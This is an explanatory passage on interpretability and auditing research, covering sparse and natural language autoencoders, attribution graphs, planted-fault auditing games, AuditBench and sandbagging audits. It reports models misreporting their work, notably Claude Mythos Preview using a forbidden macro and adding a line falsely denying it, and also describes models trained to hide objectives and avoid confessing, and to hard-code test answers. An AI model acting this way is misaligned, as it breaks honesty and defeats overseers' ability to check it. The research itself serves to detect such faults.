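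Suppose λ is 0.1 and all directions have length 1. One way to rebuild an activation uses two features with strengths 3 and 1 and leaves an error of 0.2, so its loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. Another uses 40 features with a strength of 0.25 each and leaves no error, but its loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Training favours the description with two features, although it is less accurate. Researchers hope that short descriptions pick out concepts the model uses.

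The autoencoder produces features without labels. Researchers work out what each feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most, and Amodei describes using another AI system to write the labels, since no team could read through millions of features.

The researchers trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, nearly two thirds of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million that did, fewer than the "over 30 million" that Amodei cites.

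Some features had an obvious bearing on safety, including features for security holes and backdoors in code, deception, flattery, seeking power and biological weapons. One feature activated on scam emails. Claude normally refused to write such an email, but complied when the researchers turned the feature up far enough. They warned against reading too much into the list, because a model can have a concept of lying, which it needs to understand a novel, without lying itself.

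The researchers also thought that most features were missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but their largest list of features covered only about 60% of the boroughs. Rare concepts were most often missing. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder may need about a billion features to include one for that concept. Amodei likewise supposed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Finding them all this way would have taken far more computing power than training Claude did.

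Bushnaq (2024), writing in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* in July, estimated how much is lost when a sparse autoencoder's output replaces the real activations at one layer of a language model. By this estimate, the model then predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that such conversions are hard to do properly and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway. Both may be right, since an autoencoder that misses many concepts can still help someone looking for one it captured. But failing to find an active "deception" feature would be poor evidence that the model is honest.

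### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the planned rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of how features activate one another while the model processes a single prompt.

They first trained a network of sparse features to imitate the layers of neurons that lie between Haiku's attention layers. They then ran a prompt and held the attention heads' choices of where to attend fixed. Under those conditions, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features:

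contribution of *a* to *b* = strength of *a* × weight of the link from *a* to *b*

The graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows. Additional error points stand for whatever the imitation failed to reproduce. A full graph is unreadable, so the researchers removed the weak arrows and grouped features with similar meanings.

One prompt contained the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku completed it with a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph indicated that Haiku had candidate rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, rather than finding one only when it reached the last word. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

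To see how the arithmetic works, suppose that a "rabbit" feature receives an input of 8 at the line break. If 5 comes from features for the sound, 2 from features for carrots and 1 from an error point, the graph accounts for seven eighths of the input and points to the rhyme as the main cause. (These numbers are invented.)

The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers checked it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they put in "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". They had expected to find no planning, which makes the result more convincing, because a method that only confirmed its users' guesses would have shown Haiku improvising.

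The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and a person needed several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also did not show why the attention heads attend where they do. Someone investigating a fault cannot choose a prompt that suits the method, so graphs may explain fewer than a quarter of real failures, particularly those that occur hours into a long task.

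### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's next method describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English instead of with a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published on 7 May 2026.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation, *h*, and writes a text, *z*. The activation reconstructor receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. The loss is the average squared error of the result:

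loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor lacks the information to reproduce it accurately, and the error grows. The reconstructor learns through supervised training, with the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

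The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early experiments, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. The researchers also added a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer can drift.

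They report the quality of a reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄* and the loss is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The text was therefore still missing between a fifth and two fifths of the variation, and a fault could depend on that part.

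A good score could also come from a private code, in which the wording carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the sentences.

### The replies in Russian

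During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Anthropic's researchers noticed this from the replies and used the autoencoder to look for the cause.

In one transcript, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English. They referred to Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka" in the prompt, which looked like the obvious trigger, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and in all five the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

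The researchers suspected that the model's strong tendency to look for a user's "real" language came from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The autoencoder narrowed the search for the cause, which nobody could have found by reading the odd replies alone, but it did not detect or repair the fault. A training run without the faulty examples would have tested the explanation more firmly, but the match is close enough to make the explanation very likely.

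Anthropic did this work before it released Opus 4.6. The same audit examined a case in which a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. Researchers also audited Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026. In one task that forbade macros, the model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention this, but the explanations referred to misleading a grader.

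The researchers also tested the method on an older model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted fault, and it helped an automated investigator find the cause. The method can be used after a model is released. It needs the weights, and the Russian case also needed the training data, but a developer can keep both. After release, though, users encounter the fault while the search for its cause goes on.

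### What the model thinks about being tested

The same tool can help people judge how far to trust tests done before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, without writing that it has noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies and marked the reply as "aware" if the explanation of any token referred to a test.

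The method marked 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In 7 of those 10, Opus never wrote that it suspected anything. The share it marked fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests.

These comparisons make it fairly likely that the explanations respond to something real, but the percentages mean little. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the method detected them, because the suspicions took up a small part of a long reply and a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed them.

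### Invented details

The explanations often contain plainly false statements. When given a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot couplet with Opus 4.6, and the verbalizer quoted earlier lines that did not exist.

Anyone can catch these errors by comparing the explanation with the text the model was reading, but this doesn't work for claims about what the model believes or intends, which investigators most want. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add plausible details that are not in the activation. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

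The researchers looked for signs that separate true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The researchers advise reading the explanations for themes and checking anything important by another method.

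The researchers could sometimes test an explanation by editing it. In the couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed the related words, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and used the difference to steer Opus. Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some verses became incoherent. The explanation had therefore captured something that influences the rhyme, along with much that does not.

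The other limit is compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator therefore has to decide in advance which part of a long transcript to read. Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misbehaviour as it happens, in training and in use, but this method is much too slow for that.

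### Do single neurons already make sense?

Both kinds of autoencoder add errors, which an investigator could avoid by reading the model's neurons directly, if Cammarata is right that they are readable. Reading neurons looked hopeless in 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B, a recent open-weight model, as separate halves. It estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

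According to the essay, a neuron can seem to do unrelated things because it comes to respond to more and more related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to a random mixture of things.

A second explanation describes a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in a Llama model that activates both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention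 the name.

Shone and Dunlap read what neurons add using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them were related to that fact.

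On 10 November, Cammarata's colleagues reported measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This open-weight model sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others idle. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That is a fairly easy comparison, since a passage about ships differs from random text in many ways. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and replace the real values with the predictions. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

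### The objections

Several researchers were unimpressed by the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no reason to change the overall view of interpretability much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much depends on combinations of neurons is still an open question.

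Potts's charge of a hunch was fairer in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's objection still stands. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons (strictly, of half-neurons) that someone can describe, while Hilton's 0.01% is a judgement about how much of the whole computation anyone can account for. Both could be right, because someone who can describe most of the neurons may still be unable to explain how they work together.

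The number of neurons involved gives some idea of the difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for each model's loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it must keep rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families of conventional design, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

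In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons spread over 62 layers average about 4,600 per layer. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet described one layer with fewer than 300 features. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the autoencoders lost a good deal of information, but it shows that using neurons, which leave out nothing in their layers, means having far more to read.

An investigator may not need every component required to keep the model's loss low. Keeping the loss low means preserving everything the model does with a token, while a fault usually concerns one answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built a method that traces circuits through neurons and found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. This supports starting with neurons when someone has a particular failure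 to explain, but it helps less with searching for failures nobody has noticed.

None of the neuron measurements come from a commercial model with private weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets this but thinks it fairly reasonable to expect that some of the work transfers.

### The dead salmon

A further doubt applies to every method described so far. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose signal matched the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some will match by chance. (Test 200 spots that have no connection with the pictures, at the usual 5% level, and about 10 will seem to have one.)

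*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Its own demonstration runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of trained ones, so the network has learned nothing. Even so, some directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper also cites other researchers who found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers, and plausible circuits in random networks.

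The probe can succeed even on a random network because a sentence containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and the probe can learn the difference. The information comes from the words, and the network preserves it. Something similar may be true of the autoencoder features, since text has a lot of structure that random weights do not destroy.

The simplest control is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. Suppose a probe scores higher on the trained network than on each of 20 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, or a little under 5%. This check would suit the triage probe from the previous section. If a randomised Qwen also separated most of the hazards from the harmless cases, the probe's high score would reflect the wording of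 the cases more than anything Qwen had inferred about them.

Researchers can run other controls on the same principle, such as shuffling the labels, randomising only one part of the network, or using a version from early in training. Several of these need few resources, even for a large model. Tigges and colleagues included a similar comparison, using random directions in place of neurons, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered with both random directions and those derived from their explanations.

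Controls of this sort remove explanations that have nothing to do with training. They do not help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as the deeper problem. Take a network that computes

output = max(*u*, *v*)

where *u* and *v* are both copies of the same sensor reading. Switching off *u* changes nothing, because *v* still carries the reading, and the same goes for switching off *v*. An investigator who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Another, who looks for the smallest part that can do the job alone, may report *u* as the circuit, and a third may report *v*. Large networks contain many such backups.

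The remedy is to intervene in more ways. Switching off *u* and *v* together reveals the arrangement immediately. But in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try, so the paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit the evidence, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one. Interpretability papers rarely do this.

The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses for others to test. Much of Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders was exploratory in this sense. In the Russian case, the explanations led to a prediction about the training data, which is outside the network, that it contained English prompts with foreign-language replies. An explanation made up from noise could have sounded just as plausible, but it would have been unlikely to lead anyone to those examples.

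## Tests in which investigators look for a planted fault

Anthropic's researchers found the cause of the Russian replies, but they still did not know how many other faults the model had, so they could not calculate what share of its faults they were finding.

Researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to investigators who do not know what the misbehaviour is, and count how often the investigators find it. If they find the fault in 7 of 20 investigations, the detection rate for that fault in that model is 35%. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

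### The auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. One group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about its training tried to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to help train chatbots. A reward model is a second AI system that scores the chatbot's replies roughly as a human judge would. If it has a mistaken preference, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. The researchers made up 52 such preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish, and one against advising people to see a doctor.

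They trained Haiku on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed the 52 preferences as facts about reward models. Then they trained it to act on 47 of them and held out the other five as a check. The preferences, such as chocolate in an omelette and silence about doctors, are linked only by the belief that reward models like them, so a model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. Haiku acted on those as well, and the researchers concluded that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. At first it readily admitted this aim, so they also trained it never to give its reasons.

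All the teams received the model, and all but one received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of free investigation, the organisers told every team one of the 52 behaviours. The teams had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

Some of the investigators' methods needed only a chat window. They noted the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe, and asked it to rate its own character. They also wrote the opening words of its reply as private notes, which it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. Other investigators searched the model's features with sparse autoencoders.

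Three of the four teams found the objective, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes by giving the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Any team that had those documents could get the full list of preferences from them.

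The researchers put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the incriminating documents as well as the sparse autoencoder had. The autoencoder's result therefore doesn't show that it extracted something the model was hiding, as it first appeared to. In another case the autoencoder did more than search. A chocolate omelette recipe used as a query returns only other recipes, but the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward models' preferences. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they cause the model to include chocolate.

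Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion about the training data, especially as their access to the model also varied. But later experiments that used AI agents instead of human teams also suggest that the data matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work in which agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data and failed with one whose data left out the invented documents. This is a problem for outsiders who study a released model, since they rarely have its training data. Even a developer with the data may find no document that explains a real fault.

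### The same model without its training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents investigate the same Haiku model with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the original game. They trained the autoencoders only on general text, without the invented documents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with the autoencoder but no training data found the hidden objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, agents succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

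The test was easier for the method than a real investigation would be. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward models' biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and each layer needs its own expensive autoencoder.

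A success rate of 12% can still be useful, because a developer can repeat the investigation. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

But the other 17 or 18 reports would probably point to something else, and someone would have to recognise the correct report. In the experiment, a grader that knew the answer did this.

Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the data. When the later data was available, the agents tended to assume that the fault came from it and spent their time there. With only the first-stage data, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

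### AuditBench

One model with one planted fault is a narrow basis for judging a method. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published 56 models in *AuditBench*. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours added. Some of these behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattery or attempts to make the user emotionally attached. Others appear only in certain situations: a slant towards Russia's interests in discussions of policy, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, and uncritical praise only for researchers from Anthropic.

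The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations of a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaves this way, and then told it that it was PRISM-4. These documents describe the behaviour but contain no demonstrations of it.

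Many of the models then confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers collected replies containing confessions and had another model rewrite them without the confession. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other with a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these versions confessed less often. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

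The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and change the target's instructions, and in most settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

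| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

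Text completion gives the model raw text, without chat formatting, and lets it continue. The next method has the model write what the user might say instead of the assistant's reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. All three can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

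Steering is the only white-box method among these tools. The researchers also tried four other white-box methods: a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into the words they make more likely), and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Whether such tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the target model.

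| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none, with success at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Success falls by 3.8 points |

Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average but made a difference in some cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles raised it to 14, and text completion and prefilling with a helper each raised it to 15.

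Most of the black-box tools' advantage in overall success rate comes from the models trained on documents. On those models, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after imitation training and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own misbehaviour will probably produce something similar when given raw text to continue, but a real fault may arise without any such documents. On the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 points.

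### Why useful evidence did not always help

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in these checks did not help the agent, and several possible explanations can be found in the records of its runs.

The agent often hardly used the tool. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent had prefilling, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

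Some tools also drew the agent away from methods that worked. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as a wish for self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the agent followed these false leads.

In other runs the agent had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

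A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, and models have improved a great deal since Haiku 4.5. The helper partly made up for the agent's weaknesses by using the tool for it, but that would not be enough where the agent failed to interpret what it saw.

### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, and the agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. An investigator of a real model also has to be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with an auditor that read a model's answers and then either described a hidden behaviour or reported none. On an unmodified Llama model, the auditor correctly reported none in 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the figure fell to 8%, typically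 because the model made up a goal of keeping users engaged and the auditor accepted it as real.

Take 100 models, of which 10 have a hidden fault. An auditor names the fault in 6 of those 10 and wrongly accuses half of the other 90. It makes 51 accusations and 6 are right, or about 12%, hardly better than picking a model at random. (These numbers are invented, but the measured rates are not far off.)

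A specific accusation is more useful than a vague one because an investigator can test it. If the auditor reports that a model favours Russia, anyone can ask the model about a range of policies and compare its answers with those of other models. A report that the model tries to keep users engaged is less useful because it could describe almost any chatbot.

### Are planted faults easier to find than real ones?

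Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a small, uniform set of examples, and this may leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through each model and through the original it came from. At each of the first five tokens they calculated the average difference

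*δ* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

where *h*₁ is the activation after the extra training and *h*₀ the activation before it. If the training had affected only the relevant situations, *δ* would have had nothing to do with the planted subject. In fact it often gave the subject away. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added *δ* to its activations, it began writing about how to bake a cake.

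An agent with this information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on text about cakes learns to represent cakes whatever the input. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace. The method also requires the original model, which an outside investigator may not have.

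In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily white-box tools can find a planted habit. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits in small models. One habit was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools could find it still varied widely between methods, and few patterns held throughout. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's conversations.

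Planting can also make a fault harder to find, because it can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined published models trained to follow a hidden rule about which cars to buy. The models had learned to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. The researchers also re-examined 19 models from Szablewski's group. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its habit, with a correlation of 0.76. Tests on damaged models may therefore understate how well the logit lens works, although a correlation across 19 models doesn't prove that the damage is the cause.

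A more direct approach is to try the tools on faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected replies from ordinary models, mostly to prompts from real users, and searched for their causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of the function's parameters. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

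They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. In some trials Opus saw only the conversation, and in others it could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped find planted faults in earlier work.

According to the researchers, a planted fault tends to appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, which an investigator can look for. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so it stands out less. The tools' output would include both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one led to the other. When an edit changed the behaviour, the causal link had appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output in only 0.6%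 of cases.

The result is limited because the researchers could include only faults whose causes they could check by editing a prompt, and finding those causes doesn't require looking inside the model. They also did not let Opus intervene on activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The tools may do better on harder cases, such as a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. But finding planted faults does not guarantee that the tools will find natural ones.

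Karvonen and colleagues also found that Opus could guess the cause of the Russian replies from a description of the behaviour, without looking at any activations, and could do the same for three other published examples. Someone still has to pick the right guess, but the natural language autoencoder may have contributed less to the investigation than it seemed to. Some developers have trained models to withhold facts for their own reasons, and these models offer a more natural test than a fault planted by researchers.

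### Nanda's argument for a portfolio

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception, though he had once believed it could. The usual argument for using it this way is that a deceptive model can fake its words much more easily than its internal computations. Nanda agrees that tests of behaviour have serious weaknesses but thinks interpretability's are equally serious.

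Interpretability tools miss features and reproduce activations with errors. Researchers have no ground truth about what a model is computing, so they measure progress indirectly and can't be sure that an explanation is right. An investigator who finds no sign of deception can't rule it out, because it may lie in the part of the model that nobody understands. Nanda asks whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. He doubts that either interpretability or black-box methods will reach very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better. In a summary of a later interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

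Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant flaws that no efficient inspection can find. The proof concerns deliberately hidden flaws, so it gives no reason to think that accidental faults are equally well hidden.

Tests with planted faults partly answer Nanda's point about ground truth, but only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought of planting. Their results support the rest of his argument. The best tool in AuditBench found 58% of the faults with ten guesses per run. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit with that detection rate finds nothing. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance of a fault is still

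0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5%. At the 22% detection rate for the hardest models, it falls only from 10% to about 8%.

Models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities may be even harder to identify. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team look for such models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Several white-box methods looked promising, but only after the game, when the investigators knew which models were deliberately underperforming. Taylor's group warns that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

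Nanda concludes that developers should use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A probe that takes little compute could run on all of a model's activity and pass anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate check. Imperfect methods are worth combining if they miss different faults. If one method finds 60% of faults, another finds 30%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% and find 72%. If the weaker method finds only faults that the stronger one also finds, the total stays at 60%.

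In AuditBench, two black-box methods missed different things. The agent with Petri's transcripts did worse overall than the default agent, but it found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default. The default agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 runs, compared with 37 for the agent with Petri. A developer would do better to run both agents separately than to give one agent every tool, since a noisy tool can distract it. The best evidence that a white-box method can find what other methods miss is the May 2026 test on Haiku, in which agents without the natural language autoencoder almost never found the objective.

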